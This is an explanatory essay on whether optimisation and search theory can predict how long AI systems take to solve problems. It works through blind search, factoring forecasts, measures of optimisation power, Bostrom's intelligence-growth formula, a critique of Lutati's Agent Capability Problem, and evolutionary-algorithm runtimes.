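# Can optimisation theory predict how long AI systems take to solve problems?

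## What a prediction of solving time has to state

Optimisation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how to find the best candidate, or one that is good enough, in a large set of possibilities. The theory of search covers the related case in which a candidate is either right or wrong. Much of what AI systems do fits one of these descriptions. Training a neural network is optimisation, because it looks for numerical settings that make the network's errors small. A language model that writes proofs until a checking program accepts one is doing a search.

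Researchers in these fields agree that solutions come sooner when the searcher is faster, when there are fewer candidates, or when something better than chance guides the choice of the next candidate. It is harder to estimate, before anyone has solved a problem, how many steps or hours it will take. Solving time is the number of steps, or the clock time, from starting on a problem to finding a correct solution. An advance prediction is an estimate of solving time by somebody who does not know the solution.

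### One solution among a million

The easiest case to calculate is blind search, in which the searcher tries candidates in an order that does not depend on earlier failures. In this example, the search space (the set of all candidates the searcher could try) has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 members, exactly one of which is correct. A verifier is a procedure that checks a proposed solution and returns yes or no. If the searcher draws every candidate at random and may draw the same one twice, each try succeeds with probability p = 2⁻²⁰, called the solution density.

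The chance that the first t tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵗ. The average number of tries is 1/p, or 1,048,576 here. Setting (1 − p)ᵗ equal to one half gives the median, the point by which half of all runs have succeeded. For small p, the median is very nearly 0.693/p, or about 727,000 tries. Setting the expression equal to one tenth gives 2.303/p, so 90% of runs end within about 2.4 million tries. The average is well above the median because some runs are very long, with about 37% still going after 1/p tries. After a million failures, the average number of further tries needed is still 1,048,576.

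If only the test changes, so that the candidates are numbered and each test reveals which half of the remaining ones contains the solution, then twenty tests cut 1,048,576 candidates to one. This is why a good player of the game Twenty Questions can pick out one object from about a million.

| Search rule | Average tests | Median | 90% of runs end within | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
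| Random guesses, repeats allowed | 1,048,576 | about 727,000 | about 2.4 million | no limit |
| Guesses without repeats | about 524,000 | about 524,000 | about 944,000 | 1,048,576 |
| Each test halves what remains | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Every row has the same space, the same solution and the same optimisation power (20 bits), which measures how improbable a result would be by chance. The rows differ in what a test reveals. A failed guess rules out at most one candidate in a million, while the first halving test rules out half a million. The size of the space alone is therefore not enough to tell whether to expect twenty tests or a million.

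Blind search with a known p also happens in practice. In Bitcoin, a digital payment system, computers compete to find an input for which a scrambling function gives an output below a set target. The winner adds a block of transactions to the shared ledger. One output gives no hint about any other, so the computers have to keep guessing. Bowden, Keeler and colleagues (2018), in *Block arrivals in the Bitcoin blockchain*, put the average at about 6.2 × 10²¹ tries per block and the speed of the whole network at about 10¹⁹ tries a second. That gives a wait of about 620 seconds, against the designers' target of 600. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Entropy-Based Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism*, examined about 425,000 blocks from 2016 to 2024 and found an average wait of 585 seconds. The individual waits lay close to an exponential distribution, the curve that the formula above approaches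 when p is tiny. Prediction is much easier here because the software sets p, so nobody has to estimate it. The software resets p every 2,016 blocks to keep the wait near the target.

### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim about solving time is that one method is faster than another. Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, complained that experiments on randomised search usually supported only this kind of claim. Even such a ranking can depend on how long the search is allowed to run. In one of their examples, one method was more likely to solve a problem if the search stopped before about 120 steps, but the other was more likely to solve it if the search ran longer.

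A growth rate is somewhat stronger, since it relates time to the size of the problem. In *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, Roughgarden (2020) gives the example of sorting a list of n items, where MergeSort's time grows as n log n and InsertionSort's can grow as n². Doubling the length of a long list therefore slightly more than doubles MergeSort's time and can quadruple InsertionSort's. To convert either rate into seconds, somebody has to time at least one run.

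A worst-case bound is a time that a given method never exceeds on any input of a given kind, like the 1,048,576 tests for guessing without repeats. The typical time may be far lower. The standard example is the simplex method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which the method's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yet, as Roughgarden points out, it routinely solves problems with millions of variables, and it outperforms the ellipsoid method, which has a much better worst-case bound. Roughgarden argues that a worst-case bound predicts performance accurately only when a method takes about the same time on all inputs of a given size.

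Average-case analysis replaces the worst-case input with an assumed probability distribution over inputs and calculates the typical time. The typical time can be very different from the worst-case time. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, which is quick for almost all pairs, although no known method keeps its time within a fixed power of the network's size on every pair. The result depends on the assumed distribution, and *Distributional Analysis* (2020), a later chapter of the book that Roughgarden introduces, acknowledges that the mathematics may be manageable only for the simplest distributions, which need not be realistic. In that case, a good average-case result makes fast performance plausible but does not predict it for any real set of problems.

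The strongest claim is a run-time distribution, which assigns a probability to each solving time and so gives the average, the median and the chance of meeting any deadline. Hoos and Stützle illustrate its value with a method whose average time and standard deviation are both 100 seconds. To guarantee a 99% chance of a solution, a user who knows only the average must allow 10,000 seconds. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds, and also knowing that the times follow the exponential distribution of blind search reduces it to 460. The average is even less useful when the distribution has a heavy tail, because very long times then dominate it or make it infinite. *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (2017) reports that researchers have nonetheless mostly tried to predict averages, with only a few exceptions.

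### From steps to hours

Clock time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, divided by the speed-up from parallel work. A theory of search normally covers only the number of steps. The other two quantities depend on hardware, money and how well the job can be split into parallel parts.

Occasionally all of them are available. In 1998 the EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, used a purpose-built machine to decrypt a message encrypted with DES, a standard with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. At 88 billion keys a second, trying every key takes about 227 hours, and a search that never repeats a key takes half that on average, or 114 hours. The machine found the key after 56 hours. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because about one such search in four ends that early and a single run is a poor test of an average.

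For Bitcoin, the small error came from changes in the network's total speed. The number of tries per block stays fixed for periods of 2,016 blocks, but owners keep adding machines during each period. Chen and Feng found an average wait of 590 seconds in the first half of these periods and 581 seconds in the second. Bowden and colleagues had already shown that such changes in speed make block arrivals depart from the simplest model.

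Running a search on n machines can make it less than n times as fast. Suppose each machine runs an independent copy of a randomised search, and the search ends when the first copy finishes. In blind search, the average time falls to one nth. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) works out the speed-up when every run must first complete a minimum amount of work. If the minimum is 100 steps and runs take an average of 1,000 more, the speed-up is 1,100 ÷ (100 + 1,000/n). Ten machines are then 5.5 times as fast as one, and no number of machines is more than 11 times as fast. The paper's predictions for three puzzle-like problems matched real runs very well up to 100 processor cores and were off by about 20% at 256.

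Errors in estimating the number of steps can be far larger than these. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, estimated how long it would take to split a 125-digit number into its two prime factors, which is what an attacker on RSA needs to do. He arrived at 40 quadrillion years or more, on an imaginary machine that performs one basic multiplication step per nanosecond. Atkins, Graff and colleagues, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, reported that they had factored a 129-digit number in April 1994, after using more than 1,600 ordinary machines to collect data for less than 220 days. They suspected that Rivest had miscounted a zero somewhere (he could not remember how the estimate arose), but that would explain only a factor of ten. They calculated that a newer technique would have had a fair chance of factoring the longer number in two months on Rivest's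 own imaginary machine. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than his estimate, and the whole difference comes from better methods, because Rivest had counted the steps of a method that mathematicians later replaced.

### Predictions and later fits

Forecasts of factoring times were far better when the method stayed the same. Researchers measured effort in mips years, the work done in a year by a machine running a million instructions a second. Factoring a 116-digit number with a method called the quadratic sieve had taken about 400 mips years. Scaling this up by the method's theoretical growth rate gave 950 mips years for a 120-digit number, which actually took about 825. The same scaling from 120 digits to 129 gives 4,200 mips years, and the actual figure was 4,000 to 6,000.

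The 4,200 figure deserves less credit than the 950, because Atkins and colleagues worked it out in the paper that announced their result. It uses only information they had before they started, so it is still a fair check on the scaling rule. Their actual forecast, based on trial runs, was less than 6,000.

An estimate of solving time has to be stated before the search is run, because one fitted afterwards cannot fail. Someone who learns that a search took 300,000 tries can declare that the solution density must have been about one in 300,000. The same method would have fitted three tries or three billion equally well. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes the same circular reasoning in data analysis, where a researcher finds a pattern, turns it into a hypothesis and then "tests" it on the data that suggested it.

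Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a successful prediction supports a theory more than a good fit to known facts does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out both sides. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising could not have been right by luck. John Maynard Keynes replied that it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis was proposed before or after the evidence was known, and that predictions only look stronger because people who make them usually have other grounds for their theory. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn containing an unknown proportion of black and white tickets. If someone draws many tickets, replacing each one, and hypothesises that the proportion of black tickets in the urn equals the proportion drawn, the data support that hypothesis very well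 even though it was taken directly from them.

Howson is right about the urn, and the example carries over to search as long as someone has already succeeded many times. If independent tries succeed with a constant probability p, many past runs give a good estimate of p, which can be used to predict the next run. Truchet and colleagues timed repeated runs on one machine before predicting performance on the same problems with many machines. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, went further. They trained statistical models on past runs and predicted times for inputs the models had not seen, across 11 algorithms and 35 families of problems. They could do this even though times vary enormously between inputs of equal size and there is, in their words, "little theoretical understanding of what causes this variation". But their models still needed timed runs from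 each family, and no such runs exist for a problem unlike any that people have solved.

Anyone reporting a predicted solving time therefore has to state what the forecaster needed to know beforehand, how close the prediction came, and which other problems the method applies to. For Bitcoin, the forecaster needs p, which the software sets, and the speed of the network, which the software keeps correcting for. The target was within 3% of the average wait, and the calculation transfers only to other blind searches with a known p. The factoring forecasters needed a fixed method and one measured run. They came within about 15% at 120 digits, and their rule remained tolerably accurate up to 129 digits. For a 512-bit number, which has about 155 digits, Atkins and colleagues estimated that their own program would need 500,000 mips years or more. They advised against any firm prediction, given how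 hard it had been to make a decent one in 1977. They also noted that a newer method, the number field sieve, already seemed to be faster than theirs at 116 digits. In 1999 another team used that method to factor a 512-bit number in about 8,400 mips years.

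## Optimisation power: from bits of result to a number of steps

The twenty bits in the example of one solution among a million come from a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2008. He wanted one number for how strongly a person, a machine, natural selection or any other process pushes events towards outcomes that rank high on some scale.

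Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of all possible outcomes and a way of counting them. To score an outcome, one counts the outcomes that are at least as good and divides by the total. This gives the chance that a random pick would do as well. Optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that chance:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(a random outcome is at least as good)

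Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with eight possible outcomes in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). A random pick would match or beat the second best outcome two times in eight, a chance of one quarter, so achieving that outcome counts as 2 bits of optimisation. The best outcome counts as 3 bits, the fourth best as 1 bit and the worst as none.

If some outcomes are more likely than others when nobody intervenes, we use probabilities instead of counts. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call these probabilities the default distribution. If the top two outcomes together have a default probability of one half, reaching the second best counts as only 1 bit, even though the list of outcomes has not changed.

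A blind search takes an average of 2ᵇ random draws from the default distribution to reach an outcome worth b bits. This conversion from bits to steps fails for searchers that learn from each test, such as the halving search.

### What the bits leave out

A reader called David raised this problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He compared a landscape with one hill to a landscape of the same size with many. Finding the highest point looks much harder in the second, but it counts for the same number of bits in both. Yudkowsky replied that David wanted to measure effort, whereas counting bits was not meant to describe "the structure of the space relative to a particular way of searching". One kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately. He also thought effort was a poor standard for power, because a program had recently learned to play checkers perfectly, and by that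 standard playing checkers would no longer need any optimisation power.

This reasonably defends the measure as a description of results, but it also means that nobody can work out a solving time from it. Another commenter objected that the measure leaves out both the number of trials and how many of them must happen one after another, and that it mostly reflects the size of the problem space.

In an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky had proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and called intelligence "efficient optimization". Natural selection scores badly on this measure because it needs whole ecosystems and very long periods to produce a design. A commenter on the essay pointed out that without the division, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, since it always finds the top-ranked outcome eventually.

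Participants in a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, argued over whether that objection was fair. One answered that the measure scores the outcome a system actually achieves, so a machine that spends a year on an exhaustive search and is smashed before finishing scores zero. The critic replied that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then score differently from ten years of it. They came close to agreeing that a score applies only to a particular system, with its code, hardware and available power, and not to an algorithm alone. This does little to help predict solving time, because the user now has to supply the time allowed.

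Dividing bits by resources doesn't give a constant rate either. After T random draws, the best outcome so far is typically worth about log₂ T bits. Blind search therefore reaches 10 bits after about a thousand tries and 20 bits after about a million, so the second ten bits take about a thousand times as many tries as the first ten. A forecaster who measured the rate up to 10 bits and assumed it would continue would expect to reach 20 bits after about two thousand tries. The halving search does have a constant rate of one bit per test, but the forecaster would need to know how the search works to know that.

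Richard Kennaway saw a different drawback to using a rate of bits per second in a comment on MinibearRex (2012), *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*. The rate rises in proportion to clock speed, but a desk calculator does not become intelligent when it runs a billion times faster.

The most useful example from the 2012 discussion compares subtraction with logic. In one problem, x and z are given and the task is to find a y for which x + y = z. In the other, the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the whole formula come out as required. One can choose the sizes so that a random guess has exactly the same chance of success in both. With 300 binary digits in one and 300 variables in the other, and one correct answer each, both solutions are worth 300 bits. Subtraction takes a few hundred elementary operations. For the logic problem, no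 known method avoids times that grow exponentially in the worst case. (Even simple problems about strings of bits, with equal spaces and one solution each, can have very different solving times.)

### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

It might seem that a better definition of optimisation power would repair this. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for one in 2023, hoping to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon had done for information. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), they compared the default distribution over outcomes with the distribution that results from an action. They also assumed a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. They then listed six requirements for a measure:

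- It changes continuously when its inputs do.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves it unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- It is zero when an action leaves expected utility where it was.
- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
- If an action leads to one of two distributions at random, its score is the matching average of their two scores.

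The second and third are there because a utility scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. The last makes a distribution's score an average of the scores for single outcomes.

They proved that a measure meets all six exactly when it is expected utility with some choice of zero and unit. The zero must be the expected utility of the default distribution. For example, suppose utility is money, an action raises someone's expected gain from £30 to £50, and the unit is the difference between gaining nothing and gaining £100. The action then scores 0.2. Someone who already knew the expected gains learns nothing new from this number. The proof doesn't rule out a more informative choice of unit, but the two researchers called it moderately strong evidence against one.

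Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the averaging requirement. His measure begins with a notion of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from its default distribution regardless of anyone's goals. One choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/p(x)]

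The amount of optimisation is then the size of the smallest disturbance that could have produced an expected utility at least as high. So an action that changes a lot but brings little benefit counts as little optimisation.

Garrabrant's measure and Yudkowsky's give different results for a two-outcome game that a player wins half the time by default. On Yudkowsky's scale, a win is worth 1 bit and a loss is worth nothing, so a player who does nothing already averages 0.5 bits, which breaks the fourth requirement. Garrabrant's measure gives that player zero. If the player finds a strategy that wins 90% of games, Yudkowsky's average rises to 0.9 bits and Garrabrant's measure rises to about 0.53 bits.

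All these numbers are the same whether the player found the strategy in a second or in ten years, because neither measure takes the method or its steps into account. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered defining optimisation over a sequence of events the most interesting next problem, but they did not solve it. They describe an earlier proposal by Alex Altair that includes time. It defines optimisation power through the rate at which expected utility changes, so that constant power makes utility grow exponentially. That definition fails the third requirement and also needs the curve of progress as an input.

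The default distribution can also be hard to work out. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The measure reflects this only if someone first works out how likely a taco is in each place by default. For a search problem, that likelihood is the solution density p, which is usually unknown until someone has found solutions.

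### Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same phrase for something else in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wanted to know how long a machine of roughly human intelligence would take to become far more intelligent than people, and he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean the design effort that people or the machine itself put into improving the system, and "recalcitrance" to mean how strongly the system resists improvement. Yudkowsky's quantity describes a result, whereas Bostrom's describes the effort put in, so a value for one cannot replace a value for the other.

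*Superintelligence 6*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, labels the formula "true by definition". This makes it weak as a forecast, because any rate of progress is consistent with it. If progress is slow despite great effort, for example, the formula implies that recalcitrance was high. Getting a date from the formula would require units for all three quantities and a value of recalcitrance measured beforehand. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom supplies no units.

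Benthall also shows how much depends on the way recalcitrance changes. Suppose that a system's effort on itself is proportional to its intelligence I, and that outsiders add a fixed amount, so that optimisation power is αI + β. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of growth levels off at a constant, and there is no explosion. Benthall thinks such a rise plausible because the easiest improvements may come first and leave harder ones to find.

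To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and at first gains 1 unit per month, with no outside help. With constant recalcitrance, its intelligence reaches 100 in 4.6 months. With recalcitrance proportional to intelligence, it keeps gaining 1 unit per month and takes 99 months. Both cases start at the same speed, so a forecaster could not tell them apart by measuring the initial speed.

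Bostrom's estimates of recalcitrance are mostly qualitative. According to the reading-group guide, he expected steeply diminishing returns from better diet and public health, and possibly low recalcitrance for computer hardware, since a project can buy more. He found the recalcitrance of AI algorithms hard to judge, but thought it could be very low if only one key insight were missing. From these estimates and the expected growth in effort, he concluded that the transition would probably take minutes to years, though he could not rule out decades.

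The guide's author tried to quantify parts of the argument. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its time. Its next improvement would come about 1.0005 times as fast, so this feedback would take a long time to matter. The author also looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis. Several indicators of technical progress barely changed in response, and some stayed close to a straight line. This is consistent with Bostrom's formula if recalcitrance rose along with funding, but someone in 1979 who assumed constant recalcitrance would have predicted a jump in progress. The author had not investigated the causes, so the example is a reason for caution about that assumption and only weak evidence about AI in particular.

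Bostrom did not offer the equations as forecasts. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quotes his statement that they are "intended for illustration only". In one of his examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, and he adds that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail as the system neared physical limits, "if not sooner". MIRI defends such rough quantities with the story of a Sumerian merchant who predicts, soon after the invention of writing, that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. The merchant would have been right about the direction but could not have predicted when any particular advance would happen.

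### Efficiency scores computed after the search

Other researchers have put the number of steps inside the measure itself. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

Each extra unit of K means a tenfold saving. By this measure, an amoeba following a chemical trail is estimated to be about two hundred times as efficient as a random walk, and a flatworm regenerating its head in a toxic solution about a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficient.

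The definition of K alone can't forecast an agent's search effort. It can be rearranged to give that effort as the effort of blind search divided by 10ᴷ, but calculating K from its definition requires knowing the agent's effort first. Chis-Ciure and Levin also warn that K is only as good as the model of blind search. If that model overstates the effort blind search needs, the organism looks more intelligent than it is.

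A value of K measured on one problem can give a very wrong prediction for a larger problem of the same kind. The two researchers argue that dividing by the blind cost corrects for the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't for the halving search. With 2²⁰ candidates, the blind cost is 1,048,576 and the halving cost is 20, so K is about 4.7. With 2³⁰ candidates, the same K would give a prediction of 20,480 tests, but the halving search needs only 30. The blind cost has grown about a thousandfold, while the agent's cost has grown by half. K would stay the same only if both costs grew by the same factor, and a forecaster would have to know that in advance.

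The ARC Prize Foundation uses a similar score for AI systems in ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each level as the number of moves needed by a mid-ranked human among those who succeeded, divided by the number the AI system needed, with the result squared. A system that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 gets 1%. A cap stops unusually short solutions from dominating the total, and later levels count for more.

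This measure comes closer to solving time than Yudkowsky's bits do, but it counts only moves. A system can reason for any length of time between two moves without affecting its score. The foundation also ends a run after five times the typical human number of moves, so a solution that needs more moves than that counts as a failure.

The number of moves also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The best systems had scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reached 99.9% with a different connection to the model, according to EconoTimes (October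 2026). These scores are good for comparing systems after their runs, but they don't predict how many moves a system will need in a game it has not yet played.

### The Agent Capability Problem

Shahar Lutati, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, has proposed a formula that is meant to give the cost beforehand. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, treats solving a problem as collecting information:

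predicted cost = (bits needed / bits gained per step) × cost per step

The halving search fits perfectly. Finding one candidate among 1,048,576 requires 20 bits and each test supplies 1 bit, so the search takes 20 steps. At £3 per test, it costs £60. Lutati wants AI agents to make this calculation before starting a task and to reconsider it if the predicted cost exceeds their budget.

Lutati proves that, under certain assumptions, the average cost cannot be lower than the prediction. Let the agent gain a random amount of information at each step, and let it stop at the first step, N, at which the total reaches the bits needed. The proof then goes as follows:

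1. When the agent stops, its total is at least the bits needed, so the average total is too.
2. The average total equals the average of the expected gains added up over the steps taken. This follows from the optional stopping theorem, a result about random sums that end at a random time.
3. If no step has a higher expected gain than the first, that sum is at most the first gain multiplied by the average number of steps.
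4. The average number of steps is therefore at least the bits needed divided by the first gain.

The argument requires that the gains have bounded variability and are independent given what has happened before. The expected gains must also never increase and must stay above some positive minimum. Lutati uses that minimum to derive an upper bound, which becomes very large if later steps yield much less than the first.

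Even if every assumption holds, a lower bound on the number of steps shows only that an agent with a smaller budget will, on average, run out before finishing. Lutati's criterion counts a problem as solvable when the budget is at least as large as the predicted number of steps. That doesn't follow from a lower bound, because the true number can be any amount higher.

There is a more basic fault in the definition of the bits needed. Lutati defines them as the entropy of a yes/no indicator for whether a candidate is a solution. Entropy is the average information one gets by learning an answer. If a fraction p of candidates are solutions, it is

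−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is largest at p = ½, where it equals 1 bit. For p = 2⁻²⁰ it is about 0.00002 bits, because a random candidate is almost certainly wrong and checking it therefore provides little information. So the formula gives fewer bits for rare solutions, although Lutati writes that rare solutions require more information than common ones.

Lutati defines the gain per step with the same indicator. A test that settles whether a candidate is correct gains all the information there is about whether it is correct, which is again 0.00002 bits. The predicted number of steps is therefore 0.00002 / 0.00002 = 1. This is a valid lower bound, since every search takes at least one step, but blind search takes about a million.

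The natural fix is to measure the information needed to identify which candidate is the solution, which is 20 bits. Lutati's estimation procedure does something similar. It uses the entropy of a distribution over candidates, which departs from the paper's earlier definition. With this change, the calculation gives the correct result for the halving search.

When guesses are never repeated, the expected gain rises with each guess, which the proof does not allow. The first guess gains about 0.00002 bits on average. Each failure rules out a candidate, so later guesses are more informative, and when only two candidates remain, a guess gains a whole bit. Dividing 20 bits by the first gain gives about 978,000 guesses, but the true average is about 524,000. Even in this very simple search, the supposed lower bound is nearly twice the true average.

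### The two experiments

In Lutati's first experiment, a language model had to find the slope of a straight line from noisy measurements. The slope lay between −2 and 2. At each step, the model saw its earlier measurements, chose where to measure next and gave its current estimate. The predicted number of steps was below the actual number at every noise level, and the gap grew as the noise increased.

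An example shows how wide such a gap can be. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent always measures at x = 3, the most informative point allowed, until the standard error of the slope falls to 0.01. Its initial uncertainty has a bell-shaped distribution as wide as the range from −2 to 2 implies. The agent then needs about 6.85 bits, and the first measurement gains 1.85. Lutati's formula gives 3.7 steps, but the agent needs about 1,100 measurements. The gains shrink, as the proof requires, so the lower bound is correct, but it is low by a factor of 300 because almost all the measurements come late, when each adds very little. Because the gains shrink towards zero, the upper bound grows without limit as one considers more steps.

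The number of bits also depends on how precise the answer must be. Without a specified precision, the entropy of a continuous quantity such as a slope changes with the unit of measurement and can even be negative, so "find the slope" has no definite number of bits.

The second experiment used graph colouring, in which each point of a network must be given one of three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Lutati generated 750 small random networks and discarded any that could not be coloured. Three agents worked through the rest by assigning colours and backtracking after a dead end. One chose at random, one began with the most connected points, and the third followed Lutati's information rule. Lutati measured each agent's work by the number of partial colourings it explored.

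| Points in network | Chance that two points are connected | Predicted cost | Lutati's agent | Most-connected-first agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 9.16 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 10 | 10.00 | 10.16 | 13.64 |
| 12 | 0.35 | 12 | 13.04 | 13.10 | 27.34 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 15 | 18.34 | 18.58 | 47.40 |
| 15 | 0.41 | 15 | 16.46 | 18.08 | 39.46 |

The predicted number of assignments never exceeded the actual number, and Lutati takes this as confirmation of the theorem. But in every row the prediction equals the number of points in the network. An agent that colours one point at a time needs at least 15 assignments to colour 15 points, so the bound would have held without any theory of information. The formula always gives this number if one calculates the average gain per assignment by dividing the total information by the number of points.

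Lutati also concludes that the prediction captures how difficult one problem is relative to another. Larger networks did take more steps, but the prediction captures only this effect of size. It is the same for both sets of 15-point networks, although the denser set was easier for all three agents. It is also the same for every agent, although one needed 47 steps on average and another 18. A formula for what an agent can do should at least distinguish those two. These problems are also tiny, and good methods hardly ever have to backtrack on them. When an agent backtracks a lot, solving times become difficult to predict, and the number of points is a poor guide to them.

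### What a sound version would need

The idea is partly sound. If each answer to a question supplies at most one bit, finding a hidden fact that takes 20 bits to identify requires at least 20 questions on average. Turning this into a prediction requires the entropy over possible answers, at a stated precision, and the gains over the whole search, since the slope example shows that the first gain may reveal little about the rest. Theory can supply both for halving tests and for measurements with known noise.

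Graph colouring and factoring are different, because the agent has all the relevant facts from the start. The 129-digit number that took months to factor in 1994 has only one pair of prime factors, so someone who knows the number is missing no information about them in Shannon's sense. The bits needed are therefore zero, and so is the lower bound, but the agent still has to compute the answer. Lutati runs into the same difficulty when he assigns infinite information to approximation problems that no known fast method can solve, because exhaustive search would solve every finite case given enough time.

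For these problems, "bits gained per step" would have to measure how much closer an agent gets to a solution by thinking. That depends on the agent's method and on what it learns from failed attempts about the remaining candidates. One could estimate it from the agent's earlier runs on similar problems, but the prediction would then rest on data from those runs, like the predictions of the statistical models that Hutter and colleagues trained. Levin's bound for universal search is a general theoretical guarantee that requires no earlier runs, but the size of the bound depends on the unknown solution.

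A fair test would also need a simple baseline. For graph colouring, the obvious one is a prediction based on the number of points. An information-based formula would have to be more accurate than that baseline on networks where agents backtrack heavily, and its predictions would have to be written down before the agents start.

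## Bit-string problems: one solution, the same size, very different times

Subtraction and logic problems take different times partly because people solve them by different methods. Researchers who study evolutionary algorithms can make a cleaner comparison, because they can apply one simple method to several problems and calculate the average time for each. An evolutionary algorithm makes randomly altered copies of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The simplest is the (1+1) EA, which holds one string of n bits and makes one copy at a time. Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, give its steps:

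1. Start with a random string.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n independently of the others.
3. Keep the copy if its score is at least as high as the original's. Otherwise keep the original.
4. Return to step 2.

Solving time is the number of copies made before the best string appears.

The four problems below differ only in how they score a string. In each, only the string of all 1s gets the best score.

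- OneMax: the score is the number of 1s.
- LeadingOnes: the score is the number of 1s before the first 0.
- Jump: the score rises with the number of 1s, as in OneMax, but strings that are almost right score badly. With a gap of k, these are the strings with fewer than k 0s, apart from the solution itself.
- Needle: the solution scores 1 and every other string scores 0.

There are 2ⁿ strings, so finding the best one always counts as n bits on Yudkowsky's scale. Each problem has only one solution, so differences in time can't come from the number of solutions or how they cluster.

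| Problem | Average steps for large n | Average for n = 100 | Effect of doubling n to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | e·n·ln n | 1,069 | about 2.3 times as long |
| LeadingOnes | 0.86·n² | 8,573 | 4 times as long |
| Jump, gap of 3 | e·n³ | 2.65 million | about 8 times as long |
| Needle | 1.58·2ⁿ | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰ times as long |

A computer that tested a billion strings a second would take about a microsecond to solve OneMax, under three milliseconds to solve Jump, and more than 60 trillion years to solve Needle.

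These are real advance predictions, even though the solution is written into the problem, because a forecaster needs to know the scoring rule but not the hidden string. The (1+1) EA treats 0s and 1s alike, so the time is the same whichever string is the target, as Hwang and Witt point out for OneMax.

### Where the times come from

LeadingOnes is the easiest to derive. Suppose the current string begins with i 1s, so that the next bit is a 0. A copy scores higher only if it leaves the first i bits alone, which has probability (1 − 1/n)ⁱ, and flips the next bit, which has probability 1/n. The average wait is therefore n/(1 − 1/n)ⁱ steps. Bits further to the right have not yet affected the score, so they are still random, and when the EA reaches one of them it is already a 1 half the time. As *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) explains, the solving time is a sum of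 such waits. Its average is

½ × the sum of n/(1 − 1/n)ⁱ for i = 0 to n − 1

For large n this is close to (e − 1)/2 · n², or 0.86n². *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) gives an exact formula for the sum, which yields 8,573 steps for n = 100.

On OneMax, correcting any of the wrong bits raises the score. With k 0s left, the chance that a copy flips exactly one of them and nothing else is at least k/(e·n), so the average wait is at most e·n/k. Adding these waits for every k from 1 to n gives at most e·n·(ln n + 1). The true average is lower, because a random string starts with about half its bits right and a copy sometimes corrects several at once. Hwang and Witt quote a much more precise result:

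e·n·ln n − 1.893n + 1.359 ln n + 0.598

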